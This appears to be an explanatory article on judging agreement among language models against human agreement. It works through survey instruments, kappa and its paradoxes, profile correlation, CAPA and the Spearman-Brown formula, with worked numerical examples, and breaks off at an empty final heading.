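# Human agreement as the baseline for judging agreement among language models

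## Why agreement among models needs a human comparison

Model convergence is similarity between the answers that different language models give to the same questions, especially models from different developers. A language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of human writing and produces text. Researchers now give these models questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people, with questions about what matters in life, which acts are wrong, and what a government should do. They often find that the answers are similar whichever company built the model. One worry is that a few systems advise very many people, and if those systems lean the same way, their advice will too.

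People also agree with one another on many things, so the significance of reported agreement among models depends on how much people would agree on the same questions.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave a standard values questionnaire to ten models from ten companies, five American and five Chinese. The models consistently gave high scores to benevolence, which is roughly kindness toward the people around one, and low scores to power. A group of Americans who answered the same questionnaire ranked the values, on average, in much the same order. Without that comparison, the models' agreement would be equally consistent with their sharing an outlook peculiar to machines and with their repeating what nearly everybody thinks.

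### Items, answer splits and two standard instruments

An item is a survey question or statement with a fixed list of answers. A well-known example asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with them. If 35 percent of a country's adults pick the first answer and 65 percent the second, the item's answer split in that country is 35/65. An item is called a consensus item if nearly everyone gives the same answer and a contested item if people are divided.

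The trust question comes from the World Values Survey, an international research programme that has given a largely common questionnaire to national samples of adults every few years since 1981. Its items cover family, religion, politics, trust and how justifiable people find acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes. Some items offer two options and others a ten-point scale. Researchers can use the survey to see how answers to each item split in each of the many countries it covers.

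In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He derived ten values from what he took to be universal requirements: the needs of individuals as organisms, the demands of social interaction, and the survival of groups.

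| Value | Central goal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Ambition, capability |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | A varied life |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Creativity, freedom |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice |
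| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Honesty, helpfulness |
| Tradition | Acceptance of inherited customs | Humility, devoutness |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that upset others or break norms | Obedience, politeness |
| Security | Safety and stability | Social order |

Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Achievement sits opposite benevolence, for example, because someone bent on personal success will tend to neglect others who need help. The ten scores in a person's profile are therefore not independent, which affects any count of agreement. A respondent who rates benevolence very high will probably rate power low, so two respondents who both rate benevolence very high are likely to agree on power as well.

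Schwartz's original survey listed 56 values and asked respondents to rate each as a guiding principle in their lives. By 1993 he and his collaborators had answers from 25,863 people in 44 countries, most of them schoolteachers and university students. The later Portrait Values Questionnaire is less direct. Each item describes a person to whom something is important, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. Huang and colleagues used a 40-item version that measures Schwartz's ten values. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) used a revised 57-item version, with three items for each of 19 narrower values and a scale from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). With either version, researchers usually average the items for each value and then subtract the respondent's mean rating over the whole questionnaire. This centring removes differences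 in how high or low people rate everything, while keeping the order of each person's values and the gaps between them.

Schwartz and others have found that, although individuals differ, people across cultures tend to rank values in a similar order. Rozen and colleagues, following Schwartz, call this pattern the universal value hierarchy. Any respondents that had absorbed it, whether people or programs, would appear to agree on the questionnaire.

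### A convergence claim without a human comparison

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made a broader claim than Huang's group, that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. Here, "preference" means a regular pattern in a model's choices, whatever its cause. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a ten percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Each prompt required a model to choose between two outcomes. The researchers posed each sampled pair twenty times, ten in each order, because some models favor option "A" or option "B" regardless of its content.

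From these choices they estimated a utility for every outcome, a number that is higher the more readily a model picks that outcome over others. In the statistical model they used, each utility follows a bell curve, with mean $m_x$ and variance $s_x^2$ for an outcome $x$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, one takes the gap between the two means and scales it by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}.$$

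The probability that $x$ wins is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $z$. It is one half when the means are equal and close to 1 when $x$'s mean is much higher. Each model is thus represented by a list of 500 mean utilities. To compare two models, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

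They then ranked 21 models from four developers (Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI) by score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Pairs of models had more similar utilities as scores rose, from very small models up to GPT-4o. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the group's utilities for each outcome varied. This variation shrank as scores rose, with a correlation of about −0.98. They called the pattern utility convergence and guessed that its main cause is pretraining on overlapping data.

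Mazeika and colleagues state in the checklist accompanying the conference version that they used no human subjects. Their closest substitute was to have a language model simulate the preferences of more than thirty political figures and party averages over 150 American policy proposals. The simulated politicians do disagree. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlate at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlate at 0.13. Real models, plotted beside them, sit close together. But politicians are a poor stand-in for the public because they hold office by representing opposed camps, and Llama 3.3 70B, which simulated them, is itself one of the 21 models in the convergence analysis. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that these experiments use language models in place of human participants, and they present the experiments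 as a proof of concept.

Two people's lists of 500 utilities might well be similar, since most people would put a fall in poverty above an asteroid strike and a large sum of money above ten dollars. But the lists might also be far less similar than those of two large models, if the two people differ in their tastes in kayaks and views on a carbon tax. The study cannot show which is the case. Its design would also be hard to repeat with volunteers, because the main analysis used 8,965 pairs with twenty answers each, or about 179,000 answers per model.

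Some of the rise in similarity may also reflect steadier answers from larger models, with no change in what the models favour. The smaller models were less consistent with themselves. They more often preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, such cycles made up less than 1 percent of the triples that the researchers sampled. Two noisy rankings cannot match closely even if they share the same underlying order.

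Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose between questions or tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The median rank correlation between two models' preferences over kinds of question was 0.79. That would be high if two people ranking the same kinds of question typically reached 0.3, and unremarkable if they reached 0.8.

### How human consensus could reach the models

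Models could agree with one another because the people whose writing and judgments they are trained on agree. In pretraining, a developer adjusts a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. If writers praise helpfulness far more often than domination, the model will assign a higher probability to praise of helpfulness, and models trained on much the same text will end up with much the same probabilities. In tuning, raters compare candidate answers, the developer pools their judgments into one scoring model, and further training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. Where raters disagree, the pooled score mostly follows the majority. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Jiang and co-authors that training on human feedback penalises diversity and rewards consensus answers, and Huang and colleagues likewise attribute the convergence they found to alignment training.

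The mechanism can also amplify the human agreement it passes on. If people split 60/40 between two answers to an item, two people drawn at random will give the same answer 52 percent of the time. Models that have learned this split and always return the more likely answer will agree every time, even though that answer is the one most people give.

### What "models converge" can mean

A claim that models converge can mean that they agree often, that they agree more than people do, or that they agree on something people don't agree on. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other two, so each needs its own comparison.

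A researcher can show that models agree often without human participants, using only a measure of agreement and a chance level. The chance level is how much models would agree if they answered at random. Mazeika's group and Wang's group support this kind of claim, and Mazeika's group also contrasts larger models with smaller ones.

To show that models agree more than people do, a researcher has to give people the same items and score their answers the same way. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) infers the value priorities of models and a panel of physicians from their clinical decisions, then computes the average distance between pairs within each group. The models count as a monoculture only if their average distance is significantly smaller than the physicians'. This comparison matters because a patient who gets a second opinion from another doctor hopes for a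 separate judgment, and would want to know whether a second model offers one.

The choice of human participants also matters. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) objects that most studies recruit, instruct and pay their human comparison group, and that instruction makes people more alike. A baseline from such a group may overstate how much people agree without instruction, and so understate how unusual the models are. The objection applies less to fixed-choice questionnaires, where every respondent reads the same short instructions anyway, than to open tasks such as writing or picking out what is important in a text.

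An agreement rate cannot show whether models agree on something people do not, because it doesn't measure which answer they share. If 95 percent of people accept a statement and 95 percent of models reject it, the two groups have the same agreement rate but opposite answers. To see where the models' shared answer falls, a researcher needs the human answer split for each item or the range of human value profiles. For example, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts human value profiles into archetypes and finds most leading models closest to a single one, at the extreme edge of the human range.

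Even after these distinctions, models can be alike in some ways and different in others. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with models affect users, argues that claims about homogenisation should specify whether people have become more similar in the content they produce, the direction of their value priorities or the strength of those priorities. The same applies to comparisons between models, since two models may rank the ten values identically while one gives nearly flat scores and the other extreme ones.

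### What "people agree" can mean

Human agreement is just as ambiguous. "People agree" may refer to two individuals, to the answer distributions of two groups, or to the averages of two groups, and these three kinds of agreement can differ on a single item.

A survey might ask people to rate how justifiable an act is on a scale from 1 to 10. If everyone in one country answers 5, and people in another split evenly between 1 and 9, both countries average 5. Someone who compared only averages would report perfect agreement, although the two countries have no answers in common. If both countries instead split evenly between 1 and 9, their distributions match exactly, but a person from one country and a person from the other will still give the same answer only half the time.

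Agreement between individuals is therefore the hardest of the three to reach, and agreement between averages is the easiest, because averaging over many people cancels their quirks and leaves what they share. Huang and colleagues found that people and models order the values alike, but they compared the models with a group average of people. Their result applies to the typical human ranking, and two Americans from the same sample might have ranked the values quite differently.

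The closest human counterpart to a comparison between two models seems to be a comparison between two people, though the match is imperfect. Each utility list in Mazeika's study pools twenty answers per pair, which makes it steadier than anything a person produces in one sitting. A model tuned on the pooled judgments of many raters may also behave more like their average than like any one of them. In addition, a model has more than one profile to compare. Rozen and colleagues cite Kovač and co-authors, who found that changing the context changed the values ChatGPT expressed and concluded that it is a mistake to treat a model as a single individual.

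## How agreement on a set of questions is measured

### Pairwise agreement

Pairwise agreement on an item is the probability that two respondents drawn at random choose the same option. If a share $p_k$ of a population chooses option $k$, the first person picks it with probability $p_k$ and so does the second, so both pick it with probability $p_k^2$. Adding over the options gives

$$A = \sum_k p_k^2.$$

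An 80/20 split gives an agreement rate of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A 50/50 split gives 0.50, the lowest rate possible with two options. On a ten-point scale the lowest possible rate is 0.10, so rates from yes/no items and ten-point items are not directly comparable.

Two models that always give the majority answer agree every time. That is 32 percentage points above the rate for two people on the 80/20 item and 50 points above it on the 50/50 item, where a tiny difference decides which answer is the majority's. If the models instead gave each answer as often as people do, they would agree at the same rates as two people, 0.68 and 0.50.

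The same calculation works across groups. If shares $p_k$ of one group and $q_k$ of another choose option $k$, a random member of one will agree with a random member of the other with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. A model that always gives the majority answer on the 80/20 item agrees with a random person 80 percent of the time, which is more often than two random people agree with each other. A study could therefore correctly report that models agree with people more than people agree with each other, and the only reason might be that the models never give a minority answer.

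For a small panel the squared shares are slightly off, because they include the chance of drawing the same respondent twice. If eight of ten models say "yes", there are 45 distinct pairs, of which 28 agree on "yes" and one agrees on "no". The rate is 29/45, or 0.64, and not 0.68. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), a paper on agreement statistics in nursing research, gives the general formula for $R$ respondents, of whom $R_k$ choose option $k$:

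$$A = \sum_k \frac{R_k(R_k-1)}{R(R-1)}.$$

Agreement on a question can be measured by squaring the share of respondents who gave each answer and adding the squares, or by counting the fraction of pairs of respondents who gave the same answer. The first method gives a higher rate because it counts each respondent as agreeing with themselves. In a national sample of a thousand people, the two rates are almost the same, but with three models the difference is large. If two models give one answer and the third gives another, the first method gives 0.56 and the second gives 0.33. The rate for a whole questionnaire is the average of the rates for its questions.

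### Correcting for chance

Two respondents can agree often because of habit, such as usually answering "no". The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes on measurement in health research, gives an invented example with 100 cases. Observers A and B each answer "no" on 80 cases, and they agree with each other on 80 cases in all. Observer C answers "no" every time and also agrees with A on 80 cases. By percentage agreement, B and C match A equally well.

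Chance-corrected agreement separates them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated respondents with the same overall habits would reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

To find $p_e$, one multiplies the two respondents' overall rates of using each option and adds the products. For A and B this gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. For A and C it gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

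This correction is useful for language models because some of them lean towards "yes" or towards the first option listed. However, it does not remove what people already agree on, which is what a study of convergence most needs. Suppose a population answers ten yes/no items, each of which splits 80/20, and a person's answer to one item does not predict their answers to the others. Two people chosen at random will agree on each item with probability 0.68, so their overall agreement will average 0.68.

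If "yes" is the majority answer on all ten items, a typical person says "yes" 80 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68 and kappa is 0. Rewording five of the items can make "no" the majority answer on them, for instance by changing "cheating on taxes is wrong" to "cheating on taxes is acceptable". If nobody's opinion changes with the wording, a typical person then says "yes" half the time, and chance agreement drops to 0.50. People agree exactly as often as before, but kappa rises to 0.18/0.50 = 0.36.

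When "yes" is the majority answer to every question, a researcher cannot tell whether the population shares ten opinions or just tends to say "yes", so kappa discards the whole 0.68 as possible habit. When the wording is balanced, a habit of saying "yes" can no longer produce the agreement, so kappa keeps it. That agreement still comes from the population's consensus, since these people have nothing else in common. Whether kappa removes human consensus therefore depends on how the questions are worded.

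Two models that always give the majority answer have a kappa of 1 when the wording is balanced. If "yes" is the majority answer on all ten items, however, their observed and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

Ten items are also too few to estimate kappa for a single pair. The York notes give a standard error of $\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/(n(1-p_e)^2)}$ for $n$ items. With $p_o$ = 0.68 and $p_e$ = 0.50, the standard error is 0.30 for ten items, nearly as large as the kappa of 0.36, and 0.09 for a hundred. Even 0.09 is too low for a values questionnaire, because the formula assumes unrelated items and Schwartz's values constrain one another.

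### The kappa paradox and the alternatives

Statisticians call the first half of the example the kappa paradox. Kappa falls as the answers become more lopsided, even if the percentage agreement stays the same. The usual reference is *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990). *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a university teaching page, also calls it the base rate problem.

A derivation in the York notes shows how much kappa depends on how common each answer is. Suppose two observers are each right 90 percent of the time, whatever the true answer. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 82 percent of cases. Their accuracy stays the same, but kappa is 0.64 if the true answer is "yes" in half the cases, 0.39 if it is "yes" in one case in ten, and 0.12 if it is "yes" in one case in fifty. An opinion survey full of questions that most people answer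 the same way will therefore produce low kappas for almost all people and models.

In a companion paradox, kappa can be higher for two models that answer "yes" at different rates than for two that answer "yes" at the same rate, even when both pairs agree equally often. Suppose two models agree on 70 of 100 yes/no items. If both answer "yes" 70 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.58 and kappa is 0.29. If one answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40.

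Several relatives of kappa define chance differently. Scott's pi pools the two respondents' habits into one set of rates, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to many respondents. Brennan and Prediger's coefficient ignores habits and sets chance at one over the number of options. Gwet's AC1 was a response to the paradox, and for a two-option item it sets chance at $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the overall share of "yes". This is how they score the ten items above:

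| Measure | Two people, "yes" leads on all ten | Two people, "yes" leads on five | Two majority-answer models, "yes" leads on all ten | Two majority-answer models, "yes" leads on five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.36 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Brennan and Prediger | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

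Brennan and Prediger's coefficient at least does not change with the wording of the items. But on two-option items it only rescales the raw agreement rate, and it contains no information about how people divide on the items. The other coefficients don't either, because each takes its chance level from the respondents under study or from the number of options.

Plain kappa ignores the order of the options on a scale, so on the World Values Survey's ten-point items it counts answers of 7 and 8 as a disagreement as complete as 1 and 10. Weighted kappa counts nearby answers as partial agreement. The York notes apply it to 366 patients whose health a visitor and a family doctor had each rated as poor, fair, good or excellent. Plain kappa was 0.13. Weighted kappa was 0.23 when penalties grew in proportion to the distance between ratings, and 0.35 when they grew with the square of the distance.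 The notes advise researchers to fix the weights in advance, which seems wise when the choice can almost triple the result. Merging the options into "poor or fair" and "good or excellent" had a similar effect, raising plain kappa to 0.31.

### Profile correlation

Researchers using Schwartz's questionnaires usually care less about single answers than about the pattern across values. Profile correlation measures how alike two respondents' patterns are by computing the ordinary correlation coefficient between their scores across the list of values. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. The cosine similarity that Mazeika's group used equals this correlation when each list of scores averages zero.

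A correlation ignores the average level of a respondent's scores and how widely they are spread. Ratings of 6, 5 and 4 correlate perfectly with ratings of 3, 2 and 1, though a measure of distance would put them three points apart. Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 88 similarity measures on data about emotional experience in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*. After they discarded duplicates and unsuitable measures, the remaining 43 fell into three broad clusters, with difference measures in one and product measures in another. A claim that two models are similar can therefore depend on which kind of measure the researcher chose.

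A more serious flaw of profile correlation is that any two profiles tend to be similar, because both resemble the average person's. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Researchers who compare models face the same problem as personality researchers who ask whether married couples are alike, or whether friends see a person in the same way.

Two people's scores can correlate strongly even when the two differ from the average person in opposite directions. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* (Borkenau and Leising, 2016) describes an imaginary man, Tim, who scores 5 for lazy, 7 for self-assured and 7 for friendly on scales from 0 to 9. The average person scores 3, 6 and 8, so Tim is lazier, more self-assured and less friendly than average. Suppose we add a second person, Rosa, who scores 1, 5 and 9, and so differs from the average by the same amounts in the opposite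 direction. Tim's and Rosa's raw scores still correlate at 0.87, because both are friendlier than they are lazy, as nearly everyone is.

How much the average contributes depends on the balance of two variances. Write a person's score on value $i$ as $a_i + d_i$, where $a_i$ is the population average for that value and $d_i$ is the person's own departure from it. If two people's departures are unrelated, all that their profiles have in common is $a_i$, and the expected correlation is

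$$r = \frac{V_a}{V_a + V_d},$$

where $V_a$ is the variance of the averages across values and $V_d$ the variance of one person's departures. If the shared and individual variances are equal, two people correlate at 0.5 with nothing in common but the average. If the shared variance is three times the individual one, they correlate at 0.75. A reported correlation of 0.7 between two models is hard to interpret until somebody has estimated this ratio for people on the same questionnaire.

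The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach criticised studies in which a judge predicted how another person would fill in a questionnaire and researchers treated the match between prediction and answers as a measure of empathy. In *Processes Affecting Scores on "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), a technical report that preceded his better-known 1955 article, Cronbach split the judge's squared error into separate parts. One part depends on whether the judge uses the same region of the rating scale as other people. Another, which he called stereotype accuracy, depends on whether the judge knows which items are popular in general. Only what remains after removing these and a few similar terms reflects insight into the particular person.

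Cronbach tried the method on eight applicants for interviewing jobs who had interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers to eight items. Their predictions of the average profile correlated with the true one at about 0.7, but most were poor at telling individuals apart. Although the algebra doesn't depend on the sample, Cronbach warned against generalising from eight people. His warning that researchers risk giving "psychological interpretation to mathematical artifacts" applies quite well to a table of correlations between language models.

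The average profile is also mostly favourable, because people tend to attribute good qualities to themselves and their acquaintances. Wood and Furr (2015), in *The Correlates of Similarity Estimates are Often Misleadingly Positive*, called this the normative-desirability confound and argued that it is widespread in research on couples and friends, where apparent effects of similarity may arise because both people have favourable profiles. Borkenau and Leising add that favourable descriptions resemble one another more than unfavourable ones do, perhaps because there are fewer ways to be ideal than to fall short. Two language models that developers tuned separately towards an agreeable character could likewise end up with very similar profiles without any other connection.

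### Removing the average profile

*A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008), from the same literature, provides the remedy. It separates overall similarity from normativeness, which is how closely a profile follows the average, and from distinctiveness, which is how the profile differs from the average. The procedure has four steps when applied to language models.

1. Give the questionnaire to a sample of people from the population that the claim is about, centre each person's ratings as Schwartz does, and compute the human average for each value.
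2. Subtract that human average from every model's centred scores, value by value. Call what is left the model's remainder.
3. Correlate the remainders of each pair of models from different developers.
4. Do the same for pairs of people, as a reference.

For people, step 4 gives an average correlation close to zero, because their departures from the average cancel out across the sample. If the models' remainders correlate clearly above zero, the models share something that human consensus does not explain. In the Tim and Rosa example, the subtraction changes the correlation from 0.87 to −1.

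The correlation between a single pair of models is weak evidence, because with only ten values, two unrelated sets of scores correlate above 0.63 or below −0.63 about one time in twenty. The evidence has to come from the whole panel, or from a questionnaire with more values, such as the 19-value version that Rozen and colleagues used.

It also matters what the models share. Suppose several models exaggerate the human pattern, scoring benevolence at +1.5 where people average +1.0, power at −1.5 where people average −1.0, and every other value in the same proportion. Their remainders are then half-size copies of the human average, so they correlate perfectly with one another. These models differ from people only in degree, since they are more benevolent and less interested in power than the typical person, who already leans that way. Correlating each remainder with the human average profile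 will reveal this. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* takes a related approach with couples, without subtracting an average. It keeps the raw distance between two profiles and enters their positivity as a separate predictor.

The result also depends on which average is subtracted. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, computed separate averages for men and women, since a typical man's profile may differ from a typical woman's. Similarly, if a group of models all resemble the average American, their remainders will correlate after a researcher subtracts a worldwide average, but may not correlate after the researcher subtracts an American one. If they don't, both results would be correct, because the models share an American outlook but little beyond it.

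Subtracting the models' own average instead of a human average distorts the result badly. It removes whatever all the models have in common, which is what is being investigated, and it pushes the correlations below zero. With two models, the remainders after subtraction are exact opposites, so their correlation is −1 however alike the models are. With $n$ models whose remainders vary equally, the average correlation must be $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.11 for a panel of ten, so even ten near-identical models would appear diverse. The couples study also used averages from its own sample, but the bias is negligible in a large sample of people, and its question was whether partners resembled each other more than people in general do. Pooling people and models into one average causes a milder form of the same distortion, which grows with the models' share of the pool.

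### Questions with right answers

A similar problem arises when researchers compare models on knowledge tests. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, and that agreement isn't a shared bias. Researchers have dealt with this in two ways.

One way to measure agreement is to count how often two models give the same answer to questions they both got wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for every pair of models on two leaderboards, using published answers. Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. The other, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60 percent of the time on Helm, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.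 On the Hugging Face questions they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, agreement was about five points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, and about two points higher when the models had the same developer. On the Hugging Face questions, having the same developer was associated with nearly seven more points of agreement, and a standard deviation increase in accuracy with between one and two.

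The chance level in this comparison assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but some are more tempting than others because test writers include wrong options that look right. Suppose that, among people who miss a four-option question, 70 percent choose one wrong answer, 20 percent another and 10 percent the last. Two of those people would then choose the same wrong answer 54 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), close to the models' 60 percent. Faulty answer keys could also raise the models' rate, because two good models that both give the true answer to a wrongly marked question will count as sharing an error. Kim's group did not compare the models' wrong answers with those of human test-takers, so the 60 percent figure is evidence that models make the same mistakes, but not that they do so more than students.

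Other studies have found the same pattern with other questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 problems that all 37 of its models got wrong and measured the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, that share would be about 23 percent rather than 11, because some option always comes out ahead by luck. The actual share ranged from about 23 to 100 percent. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of its 15 models scored 84 percent, below the best single model's 91, although at least one model had the right answer on 98 percent of the questions. The paper attributes much of this to attractive wrong options, as one would expect from the arithmetic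 above.

The other approach keeps all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It extends error consistency, an earlier measure of how often two systems were both right or both wrong, which counted two different wrong answers as agreement.

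CAPA has the same form as kappa. To compute observed agreement, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, add the products for each question and average over the questions. They use probabilities because two models can be nearly the same even when their top answers differ, as when there are two options and each model is 51 percent sure of a different one.

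For chance agreement, they imagine two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their mistakes evenly. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has $m$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}.$$

Two models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence, would agree on about 65 percent of the questions (0.64 + 0.04/3) if they were independent. If they actually agree on 85 percent, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The paper argues that ordinary kappa would not work here because its chance term requires categories that mean the same thing from question to question, and the options of a multiple-choice test can be put in any order.

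Goel's group computed CAPA for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They found only a slight tendency for similarity to be higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Both this result and Kim's are based on models that were public by early 2025.

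### Why these corrections do not fit value questions

Both methods need an answer key, so they can't be applied to questions such as whether divorce is justifiable or whether most people can be trusted. Kim's method requires knowing when two models are both wrong, and the chance term in CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to the correct option. CAPA's observed agreement term can still be computed without a key, since it is the cross-group formula from the start of this section with each model's probabilities in place of a group's answer shares. Without the chance term, however, it is only a raw agreement rate.

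One could use the majority human answer as the answer key. Kim and colleagues did something close to this in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They treated human ratings as the truth and correlated the models' deviations from them, while noting that such ratings are subjective. Using the majority answer as the key is much harder to defend for opinions, because it counts agreement with the majority as accuracy and dissent as error. It also treats an item that splits 51/49 the same as one that splits 99/1. On yes/no items, it makes the test of shared errors uninformative, because two models that both depart from the majority must give the same answer.

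Excess agreement is the agreement left after subtracting what a stated baseline predicts. That baseline can be the agreement predicted by how people split on the same question. Suppose nine of ten models answer "yes" to an item and one answers "no". Of the 45 pairs of models, 36 agree, which is 80 percent. If people split 80/20 on the item, two people chosen at random would agree 68 percent of the time, so the models' excess agreement is 12 percentage points. If people split 50/50, the same ten answers give an excess of 30 points.

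## Comparing models with individuals, with repeated answers and with group averages

The 30-point excess in that last example comes from comparing the models with two people drawn at random. A researcher could also compare the models with one person who answers the same questions twice, or with the average answers of two separate groups. The choice matters because one person's answers usually vary less between occasions than answers vary between people, and group averages vary less still.

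Suppose that on a values questionnaire two people's profiles typically correlate at 0.2, one person's profiles from two occasions correlate at 0.7, and the mean profiles of two groups of 36 people correlate at 0.9. If two models' profiles correlate at 0.8, the models agree far more than two people do, slightly more than one person does on two occasions, and less than the two group averages do.

### From two people to two crowds

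The figures of 0.2 and 0.9 can come from one and the same population. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, converts one into the other. It starts from the split of a person's score on value $i$ into the population average $a_i$ and the person's own departure $d_i$, which gave the correlation between two people as $r = V_a/(V_a + V_d)$. Now average the profiles of $n$ people. The population average stays as it was, but the departures partly cancel, and if they are unrelated their variance shrinks to $V_d/n$. The means of two such groups therefore correlate at

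$$r_n = \frac{V_a}{V_a + V_d/n}.$$

Setting one person's total variance to 1 makes $V_a = r$ and $V_d = 1 - r$, so that

$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With $r$ = 0.2 and $n$ = 36, this is 7.2/8 = 0.9. The individuals inside the groups still agree as little as before.

The formula needs very little data. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) tests it on people's ratings of how similar two words are. Measuring directly how well two groups of 13 raters agree takes 26 ratings of each word pair, while the formula predicts the result from two. In *SCRIBE* (2026), two people's semantic ratings correlated at 0.40 when they rated items out of context and at 0.25 to 0.27 in context. According to the formula, reaching a correlation of 0.90 would need groups of about 14 raters out of context and 25 to 29 in context.

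Solving for $n$ gives the equivalent crowd size, the number of people each of two groups would need for their means to correlate as highly as two models do. If the models correlate at $R$ and two people at $r$,

$$n = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}.$$

| Correlation between two people | Models correlate at 0.6 | Models correlate at 0.8 | Models correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.5 | 36 | 81 |
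| 0.2 | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.3 |

A crowd size below 1 means that the models agree less than two people do. Wang's group found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between models. This is equivalent to a crowd size of about nine if two people's answers correlate at 0.3, and about one if they correlate at 0.8.

Researchers have to measure that human correlation in the same way as the models'. *PainterBench* (2026) uses the inverted formula to decide how many ratings of each drawing to collect, and its correlation counts a rater's general severity as disagreement. Profile correlation ignores severity, so a human correlation of one kind cannot be used to calculate a crowd size for models scored with the other.

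The formula also assumes that both groups come from one population. The averages of groups from two countries converge on different values, so the correlation between them levels off below 1 however large the groups become. The formula further assumes that people's departures from the average are unrelated, so it predicts poorly what happens when researchers pool models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to a panel of five model judges and treats the result as an upper bound because the judges come from different providers and are not interchangeable.

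A large equivalent crowd size, like a high agreement rate, does not show that either model is close to the human average. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) measures closeness to people with rater equivalence, the number of people whose mean rating predicts everyone else's mean as well as the model does. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group mean better than those of 29 of the 36 individual participants, but its rater equivalence was only about two. These results are consistent because the mean of even two people predicts the group mean better than most single people do. Averaging the ratings of more people improved the prediction a great deal, while averaging the ratings of several models improved it only a little, perhaps because the models were less independent of one another than the people were.

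### The case for crowds and the case for individuals

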